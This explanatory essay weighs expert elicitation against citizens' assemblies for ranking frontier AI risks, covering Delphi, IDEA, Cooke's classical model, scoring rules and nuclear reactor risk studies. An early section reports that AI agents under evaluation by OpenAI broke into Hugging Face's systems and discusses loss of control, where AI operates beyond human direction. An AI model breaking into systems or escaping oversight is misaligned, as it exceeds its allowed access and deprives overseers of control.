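# Should Lay Deliberation or Expert Elicitation Set Priorities for Frontier AI Risk Governance?

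## What setting priorities among AI risks involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write text and software, and "agents" that use these models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same system can help a programmer, a fraudster or somebody trying to build a weapon, so the risks range from everyday crime to millions of deaths. Governments and AI companies cannot work on all these risks at once, so setting priorities means deciding which ones get attention, money and rules first.

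Two structured methods could help set priorities among AI risks. Expert elicitation collects probability estimates from specialists, while lay deliberation asks ordinary people to study a question, hear witnesses and make recommendations. The case for each depends on what goes into a priority, which includes both questions of fact that specialists may know better and choices about what matters most.

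### The risks at issue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from made-up facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and include lost jobs and people becoming less able to make informed choices.

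The evidence for these risks is very uneven. Fraud is a familiar harm, but nobody has good figures on how common AI-assisted fraud is. Much of the concern about biological weapons comes from tests. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence predates December 2025.

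In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the end of the incident does not assure us that people can reliably control agents today. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. It defines loss of control more loosely than the definition above, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whether or not they can regain control. How urgent the risk looks depends partly on which definition a government uses.

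Incident counts help set priorities mainly for harms that already happen. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It listed about 2,700 in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). More press coverage, or a change in how the monitor collects reports, can raise those totals without any rise in harm. Such a record also contains little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, even likely ones.

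### Who sets priorities now

Companies set many of the working priorities themselves. Safety frameworks became standard among them after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. In its framework, a company names the severe harms it will test for, which is already a priority decision, and the level of capability at which it will add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research as three risks that the main companies track, and does not include fraud or unemployment.

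These documents change quickly. Anthropic brought three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, into force between late April and early July 2026. The current version, 3.4, dates from July 8. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, the company was applying the framework to a new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that no earlier OpenAI model had received and that requires stronger safeguards.

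Governments have begun to intervene more directly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two models over cyber concerns, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time for capability assessments. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but is not publishing it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders cannot check which risks it prioritizes. California has a frontier AI law, SB 53, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, treats its implementation as unfinished. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. China has separate rules for generative AI services, the labelling of synthetic content, human-like chatbots and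 agents.

The EU AI Act sorts applications by level of risk and sets different duties for each level. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold identifies which models deserve scrutiny, but not which of a model's risks deserve the most.

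The International AI Safety Report presents evidence but makes no policy recommendations, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both groups of experts still shape priorities through what they choose to cover. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability, and so dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, covers seven domains, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety.

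Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies built on it will leave them out too. This dispute is about framing, the choice of which questions, options and outcomes a process considers. That choice can determine much of the result before anyone estimates a probability.

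The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, goes further than these bodies by proposing an order of response. It rates each situation on urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The organisation recommends quick containment for urgent but localised harms, long-term monitoring for slow, widespread ones, and tests and safeguards before release for situations that score high on both dimensions. The scheme is sensible, but neither dimension has a clear place for the probability of an event that has never occurred, so it offers no way to weigh a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe against daily fraud.

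Public participation is a small part of the conference's index of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It shares one of the index's 22 indicators with media oversight, risk communication and AI literacy.

### The parts of a priority

Setting priorities usually starts with expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and spend effort in proportion. Expected harm alone is not enough to decide where to act first.

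| Part of a priority | The question | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the harm within a set period? | Factual |
| Severity | How much harm would follow, on a common scale? | Mixed |
| Weight | Should some kinds of harm count for more than their size? | Evaluative |
| Cost and effect of action | What would a measure cost, and how far would it cut the risk? | Mixed, mostly factual |
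| Who bears the risk | Who is exposed, and is that fair? | Mixed |

A question can be factual when no one knows the answer. For example, whether an engineered pandemic will begin in the next five years is a question about the world, and evidence bears on it, even if that evidence is thin.

Severity is only partly factual. A death toll is a fact, but somebody has to decide how deaths compare with lost money or lost freedoms before putting them on the same scale. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, the top level included both more than 1 million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating those two thresholds as equal would value a life at $100,000. The researchers did not intend the scale as an exchange rate, and they warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. Still, experts who answer on such a scale have to express their beliefs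 about the world using somebody else's judgment of how harms compare.

Assessing a safeguard also requires both evidence and value judgments. Researchers can test how far it reduces misuse. But its drawbacks may include slower medical research or closer surveillance of users, and weighing those alongside its financial cost requires a judgment about how much they matter.

Researchers can measure who is exposed to a risk, but they can't measure whether a company may fairly profit from a product while strangers bear part of the danger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the public is the most exposed party in aviation and pharmaceuticals, as it is in AI, while manufacturers and regulators have most of the responsibility for prevention. Those industries have binding standards, enforcement and liability to address this gap between exposure and responsibility,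 but for AI such arrangements are new or missing.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the parts interact. Suppose that over five years AI-assisted fraud is certain to occur and causes 50 units of harm, while an engineered pandemic has a 0.3% chance of occurring and would cause 10,000 units.

- Fraud: 1 × 50 = 50
- Pandemic: 0.003 × 10,000 = 30

Fraud ranks first. If the probability of the pandemic is 1%, its expected harm is 100 and it ranks above fraud. The two risks are equal at 0.5%, so two specialists who estimate 0.3% and 1% would give a minister opposite rankings, even though their disagreement is modest and concerns an event neither has ever observed.

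If the probability returns to 0.3% but harm that strikes all at once counts double, the pandemic scores 0.003 × 10,000 × 2 = 60 and again ranks first, although nothing about the world has changed. Evidence, such as experiments on whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory, can inform the probability estimate. The multiplier is a choice of values, and no experiment could show that two is more correct than one.

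A sudden disaster may do extra damage by overwhelming hospitals or stopping food deliveries. That damage is part of the disaster's severity and belongs in the 10,000 units. The weight should include only the concern that remains after all the damage is counted, but people who argue for a higher weight often have in mind some of the extra damage as well as this remaining concern.

The ranking of risks can also differ from the ranking of actions to take. In the original example, fraud is the larger risk, by 50 units to 30. But if the same budget could either cut fraud by a tenth, saving 5 units, or halve the chance of the pandemic, saving 15, it would be better spent on the pandemic.

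### Expert elicitation, lay deliberation and their neighbours

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining quantified judgements, with their uncertainty, from specialists. The organiser asks a precise question with a date attached, and each specialist answers with a probability or a range. Members of an expert committee instead discuss the evidence and produce a common text. The International AI Safety Report is produced this way. Its writers draft, panels of reviewers comment, and the chair takes final responsibility. Readers get a careful synthesis, but they cannot see how much the contributors' individual estimates would differ. Committees can also borrow from elicitation, as the 2026 edition does in the forecasts of AI capabilities that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

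In lay deliberation, non-specialists receive evidence, question witnesses, discuss the issue and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose participants by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public, and a large one a citizens' assembly.

An opinion poll also reaches a cross-section of the public, but it records the views people already hold, and respondents don't study the question or discuss it with each other. Stakeholder consultations mostly involve companies, campaign groups and professional bodies with an interest to defend, and people who never hear about them don't take part. A referendum is open to every voter and often settles the matter, but voters answer a single fixed question, which is awkward for ranking two dozen risks, and they don't have to look at the evidence first.

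Some parts of setting priorities are both factual and evaluative, which makes it hard to leave the facts to experts and the values to the public. Experts need a severity scale before they can rate risks, and building one involves value judgments. A citizens' panel, in turn, can't sensibly decide how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves without some idea of what one would involve.

### Six tests of a method

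The two methods have different strengths, so a comparison needs several tests: accuracy, stability, coverage of concerns, legitimacy, speed and influence on decisions.

A factual judgement is accurate if it matches what happens. For probabilities, the main measure of accuracy is calibration, meaning that about one in ten of the events a forecaster puts at 10% should occur. Researchers can almost never check this for rare catastrophes, so they have to infer accuracy from easier questions. The test of accuracy also applies to lay panels, which may misunderstand what a witness told them, but it does not apply to the choice of a weight.

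A stable method gives much the same result when repeated with a second panel of the same kind, or with the same panel and a reworded question. In the invented example, a change from 0.3% to 0.6% would reverse the ranking, so even small changes can matter.

A method meets the coverage criterion if it identifies the harms that matter to the people exposed to them. A method can assess three risks accurately and still miss a fourth.

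A decision is legitimate if the people who must live with it, including those who lose by it, have good reason to accept it. A fair procedure can produce a decision that is legitimate but unpopular. Expert bodies need legitimacy as much as assemblies do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy.

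Speed matters a lot in setting priorities among AI risks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concluded that one report a year could not capture the pace of change, and they published an early update. A citizens' assembly that needs months to recruit, brief and hear its members has the same difficulty keeping up.

Influence is the hardest of the six to establish. It requires showing that a government or company acted differently because of the result, by comparing its plans before the process with its actions afterwards and ruling out other causes. A published response or a minister's thanks is weak evidence. The influence of bodies with a non-prescriptive mandate is especially hard to assess because they make no recommendations to follow or reject.

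## How expert elicitation turns judgement into probabilities

In the invented example of fraud and a pandemic, the ranking depended on whether a specialist put the probability of the pandemic at 0.3% or 1%. Expert elicitation is meant to obtain that number with as little distortion as possible from vague wording, group pressure and overconfidence. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how it has since spread from reactor safety to fields such as public health and volcanology.

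### From choosing experts to a first estimate

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate change, writes that an elicitation needs people who cover all the major schools of thought in a field, rather than the representative sample an opinion poll needs. Organisers can't easily tell in advance who will be good at the task. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other tracked experience and publications, but not performance. Volunteers can also skew a panel. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers planning trials in rare diseases, warns that the clinicians keenest to take part may have the strongest views on the treatment, and advises organisers to record why others decline.

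The question must be one that somebody could later settle. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague, because two people who knew all the facts could still disagree. "Will a pathogen designed with an AI model's help kill more than 1 million people before 2032?" is better, though the organiser still has to define "help". In Morgan's teaching example, the question to a colleague is how long the drive to the airport will take in normal traffic, with no ice storms or presidential motorcades.

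Experts have to answer in numbers, because people use words like "likely" very differently. When members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to the word, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. Some members called probabilities "likely" that others called "not likely".

Experts then receive a briefing on the evidence and some training in probability. Jiang and colleagues suggest a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow. A good briefing also counters the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Morgan usually brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out a study that conflicts with an answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but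 more often the expert has a reason to distrust it.

Next, each expert privately gives an estimate with a range. People who start from one figure tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring, so Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In his airport example, the colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes, then remembers under questioning a trip that took 60 and raises the maximum to 65. Jiang and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and then how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies in the range.

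Experts' ranges still tend to be too narrow, even in physics. For more than two decades, the stated uncertainty range around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement.

Standard procedures assume that a subjective probability can capture what an expert knows, but *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* cites work in decision theory showing that it may not. An expert who finds any probability from 0.1% to 10% defensible still has to pick one figure, and readers may overestimate how firmly the expert believes it.

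### Delphi, IDEA and forecasting tournaments

The main protocols differ most in what happens after the first estimate. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and written reasons separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually until they converge. Anonymity keeps panellists from deferring to a famous colleague. However, they can still converge by giving way to the majority, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tests AI models as panellists.

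The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) descends from Delphi but adds open discussion. Experts research the question, estimate privately, discuss their differences, and then make a second private estimate. An analyst combines these second estimates. The discussion brings out evidence and exposes different readings of the question, but the experts don't have to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, scores stayed anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. Jiang and colleagues allow two to six weeks for the elicitation, after up to four months of preparation. IDEA's developers report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate.

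Organisers of forecasting tournaments put many questions to a large crowd, score the answers as the outcomes become known, and give more weight to the forecasters with the best track records. In a five-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that this selection effectively gave 98% of participants no weight.

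| Step | Delphi | IDEA | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | A panel of specialists | A varied panel, mostly specialists | Hundreds or thousands, many of them generalists |
| Question | May never resolve | May never resolve | Has to resolve during the contest |
| Feedback | Anonymous summary of figures and reasons | Others' figures, then discussion | Scores, sometimes team discussion |
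| Revision | Further rounds, often until answers converge | One second private estimate | Usually any time before the question closes |
| Pooling | Usually a median or mean | Usually an equal-weight mean | Often favours the best past forecasters |

Non-specialists have done very well in some forecasting tournaments. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* (2023) mentions one in which the best amateurs reportedly beat CIA analysts by 30%. But tournaments need questions that can be resolved soon, and many questions about catastrophe can't be. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and nuclear-armed states that Tetlock's project first requested in 1988 and 1997. The researchers could not score all of them until 2022.

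It is hard to say which protocol is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options, ran its own experiments, and found that the recommendations for almost every choice of method had little empirical support.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by testing them. In his "classical model", experts answer the target questions and a set of seed questions, usually about ten, from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. The seed questions shouldn't test general knowledge, because specialists are no better at it than anyone else and their scores on it don't predict how well they will judge matters in their own field.

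For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub>. After N seed questions, the analyst counts the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>4</sub>. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as

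r = 2N × [s<sub>1</sub> ln(s<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>) + s<sub>2</sub> ln(s<sub>2</sub>/p<sub>2</sub>) + s<sub>3</sub> ln(s<sub>3</sub>/p<sub>3</sub>) + s<sub>4</sub> ln(s<sub>4</sub>/p<sub>4</sub>)]

A perfect match gives r = 0. The **calibration score** is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get an r at least as large as the one observed. The analyst finds it using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. As a simpler illustration, a well-calibrated expert should miss with about one in ten 90% ranges. The chance of three or more misses in ten is 0.07, and the chance of five or more is 0.002.

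An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards precision. The **information score** measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is relative to a flat background distribution. The background covers all the panel's answers and the true answer if known, usually with a 10% margin at each end. If f is the expert's density and g the background's, the score for one question is the average of ln(f/g) under f. The analyst then averages the scores across questions. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range.

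The weight before normalisation is

w = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α, and otherwise 0

The analyst divides each w by the panel's total so that the weights add up to 1. The cut-off α is there so that experts maximise their long-run score only by stating what they really believe. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to set α. Analysts can choose the value that gives the combined panel the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can also fix it at a level such as 0.05, or set it so low that every expert keeps some weight.

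Here is an invented case with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

C gives the narrowest ranges, but the true value falls outside six of them. Suppose the target question is whether some quantity will exceed a danger level, and A's answers imply a 10% chance, B's 2% and C's 60%. Equal weights give 24%. The performance weights give 0.57 × 10% + 0.43 × 2%, or about 6.6%.

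Weights can be just as uneven in real panels. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review describes nine specialists who estimated what invasive species cost the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and the expert with the lowest calibration score had the highest information score. Only two experts received any weight. On the seed questions, the panel's calibration score was 0.93 with performance weights and 0.04 with equal weights. But the median estimates of the damage were similar under both schemes, so the choice of weights mostly affected the width of the ranges.

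Only 87 of the 322 experts in 33 studies had calibration scores above 0.05. This is a poor result for established specialists and a good reason to test them.

### Do the weights work beyond the seed questions?

A panel that does well on the questions used to set its weights may do worse on new ones. Researchers can rarely check this against the target questions, because nobody could answer those. They later obtained answers to the target questions in only two of 45 early studies that used the model. Analysts usually cross-validate instead, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

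The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Using the same technique, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

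Cooke replied that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the record so far has equal numbers of heads and tails. The two experts get equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and their combined probability for the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a question always shifts weight away from the experts who did best on it, and the combined forecast is then scored on that same question. The example uses simplified weights, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size in a real panel.

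Colson and Cooke's 2017 study instead split the seed questions in many different ways, and its main test used the splits in which 80% of the questions set the weights. Performance weights outscored equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The score was calibration multiplied by information. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels had about twice the information of the equally weighted ones, but only about 75% of their calibration score. They scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. That isn't clearly an improvement for a minister worried about a rare disaster, whose main fear is a range that leaves out the truth.

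Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) took another approach, shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. Cooke later extended this test to 58 studies. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In most studies they didn't, although Cooke estimates that luck could still account for the differences in a fifth to a quarter of them. So some experts are better than others at seed questions. We can only assume that their advantage carries over to the target questions, and this assumption is safest when the two kinds of question are alike. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote much of the work that validates it.

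### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)<sup>2</sup>

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Organisers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. (Some versions also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every figure.)

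Suppose two forecasters give a disaster a 0.1% and a 1% chance, and it does not happen.

- Forecast of 0.1%: 0.001<sup>2</sup> = 0.000001
- Forecast of 1%: 0.01<sup>2</sup> = 0.0001

When an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% beats one of 1% by 0.000099 on the Brier score. On an everyday question where the event does happen, a forecast of 70% beats one of 60% by 0.07, about 700 times as much. A forecaster's average score therefore depends almost entirely on everyday questions, even though the tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% is enough to reverse the ranking of fraud and the pandemic.

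A logarithmic score penalises the 0.1% forecast much more heavily if the disaster happens, but it also barely separates the two forecasters if no disaster occurs. Too few events occur to tell them apart. If each of 100 independent questions has a 1% chance of an event, there is a 37% chance that none occurs. It takes about 300 questions for that chance to fall below 5%.

Cooke also objects to scores that judge one question at a time. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails, though the run of heads would be strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. His calibration score avoids this by comparing frequencies across the whole set of questions, but it doesn't help much with rare events either. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert expects only half an answer below the 5th percentile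 and half above the 95th. Cooke accepts that so few questions reveal only gross differences, so an expert can pass this test easily and still be wrong by a factor of ten about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. An analyst who wants a single figure can take the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five figures.

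| Rule | All five experts | Without the 40% expert | With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.2% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.72% | 0.27% | 0.29% |

The highest estimate accounts for 8 of the 9.2 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, so whoever decides whether to invite that expert largely determines the result. The geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest estimate. It falls by more than half when the least worried expert's estimate changes from one in ten thousand to one in a million, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. No track record could show whether one in ten thousand or one in a million was the better estimate. Either change in the table would also take the geometric mean below 0.5%, the point where fraud and the pandemic tie, and so reverse their ranking.

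The geometric mean also has a technical flaw. Applying it separately to the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't gives two figures that don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them so that they do raises the estimate here from 0.72% to 0.81%.

The validation data are of limited help in choosing a rule for combining experts' judgements. Colson and Cooke found that averaging experts' percentiles, which is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of their distributions, made panels badly overconfident. The combined estimates failed a standard calibration test in 18 of 33 studies. This is evidence against rules that shrink disagreement, but the studies concerned measurable quantities, not the chance of a single catastrophe.

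Morgan would generally not pool experts' estimates. He argues that if experts have different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement, and that it is better to show the spread. In the example, a minister can see from the range of 0.01% to 40% that the panel disagrees about something basic, which none of the averages would show. A minister who has to rank risks still needs some figure, but can check whether the ranking changes under a different pooling rule.

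### When elicitation is worth doing

According to Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), elicitation can be a sensible addition to other evidence when a decision has to come before the research that would settle the question. It is neither cheap nor easy, and organisations misuse it when they treat it as a low-cost replacement for that research. The protocol needs careful development and repeated testing, and the results need to be numbers.

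Morgan's most demanding condition is that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic. People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast it. He is most doubtful about questions whose answers depend on individual and social behaviour, rather than on facts that scientists can study through measurement and well-tested models. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal target for elicitation, because researchers could measure it in principle but not in practice. They also advise against quantifying an uncertainty that would make little difference to the decision.

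AI risks raise both kinds of question. Asking how much a model improves a novice's success at a laboratory task is like asking the toxicity question, and an experiment can provide seed questions close to the target. Whether anyone will use that help to attack, and how governments will respond, depends on human behaviour. An estimate of deaths from AI-assisted biological weapons must combine all of these. Analysts can ask experts about each part separately, so readers can see which figures come from measurable skill and which from guesses about what people will do.

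## Expert risk estimates in nuclear power and spaceflight

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have been splitting catastrophes into parts and estimating each part. Several decades of reactor operation and 135 Space Shuttle flights now provide a record to compare with expert estimates of rare disasters. The comparison is rough because there have been few accidents, but critics have also been able to check how the experts reached their figures.

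### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of what a major reactor accident would do. Some of the experts it consulted refused to say how likely one was. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the commission's successor, describes what followed. In the mid-1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC recognised that these figures were far too optimistic and did not publish them. It also withheld an update to the 1957 study that had found worse consequences. When a senator asked to see the update in 1970, the AEC refused but promised a new study.

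The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million.

No large commercial reactor in the US had melted down, so the team calculated the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller events rather than guessing it directly. An **event tree** starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A **fault tree** starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The team took failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes from operating records, often from other industries,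 and used engineers' judgement where records were missing.

An invented example shows the method's appeal and its main weakness. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and two backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million reactor-years. But suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. Both pumps then fail slightly more than one time in 1,000, and the accident is about 11 times as likely.

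Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The executive summary compared the danger with other risks. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, and estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people at the 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many. The team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and wrote that a broader part of society should decide.

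### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group included past critics and defenders of it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

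Some of the data were sparse, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail before applying the results to 98 others. The reviewers also objected to how the team treated failures with a common cause. In one calculation, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000.

- If rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion.
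- If one failure in 100 affects all the rods, all three fail one time in a million.
- The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds, which is one in a billion.

An arithmetic mean of the same two figures would have been one in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurdly low and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

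The reviewers did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that the odds at a racetrack are subjective and match the results well over time, because the people who set them have seen many races. They were more worried about judgements about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

There was more agreement on the width of the range than on the size of the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that WASH-1400 had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on television, in the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen himself accepted the criticism about uncertainty. Some in the industry thought this criticism was too strong. *WASH-1400: A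 Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) cites an industry report that found the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly understated".

Lewis and colleagues were most confident in the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down were important sources of risk. The reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect this.

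In 1975, the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". In its policy statement of January 1979, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using parts of the study that rested on adequate data, and it supported wider use of risk assessment in regulation.

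### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Ambiguous instruments misled the operators, who switched off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, a small leak that leads to core damage, and had predicted that the containment would hold. It had not included operators turning off the pumps because they misread a meter. As Bartel notes, the study's pressurised-water reactor also came from a different manufacturer, so the accident sequences are not directly comparable.

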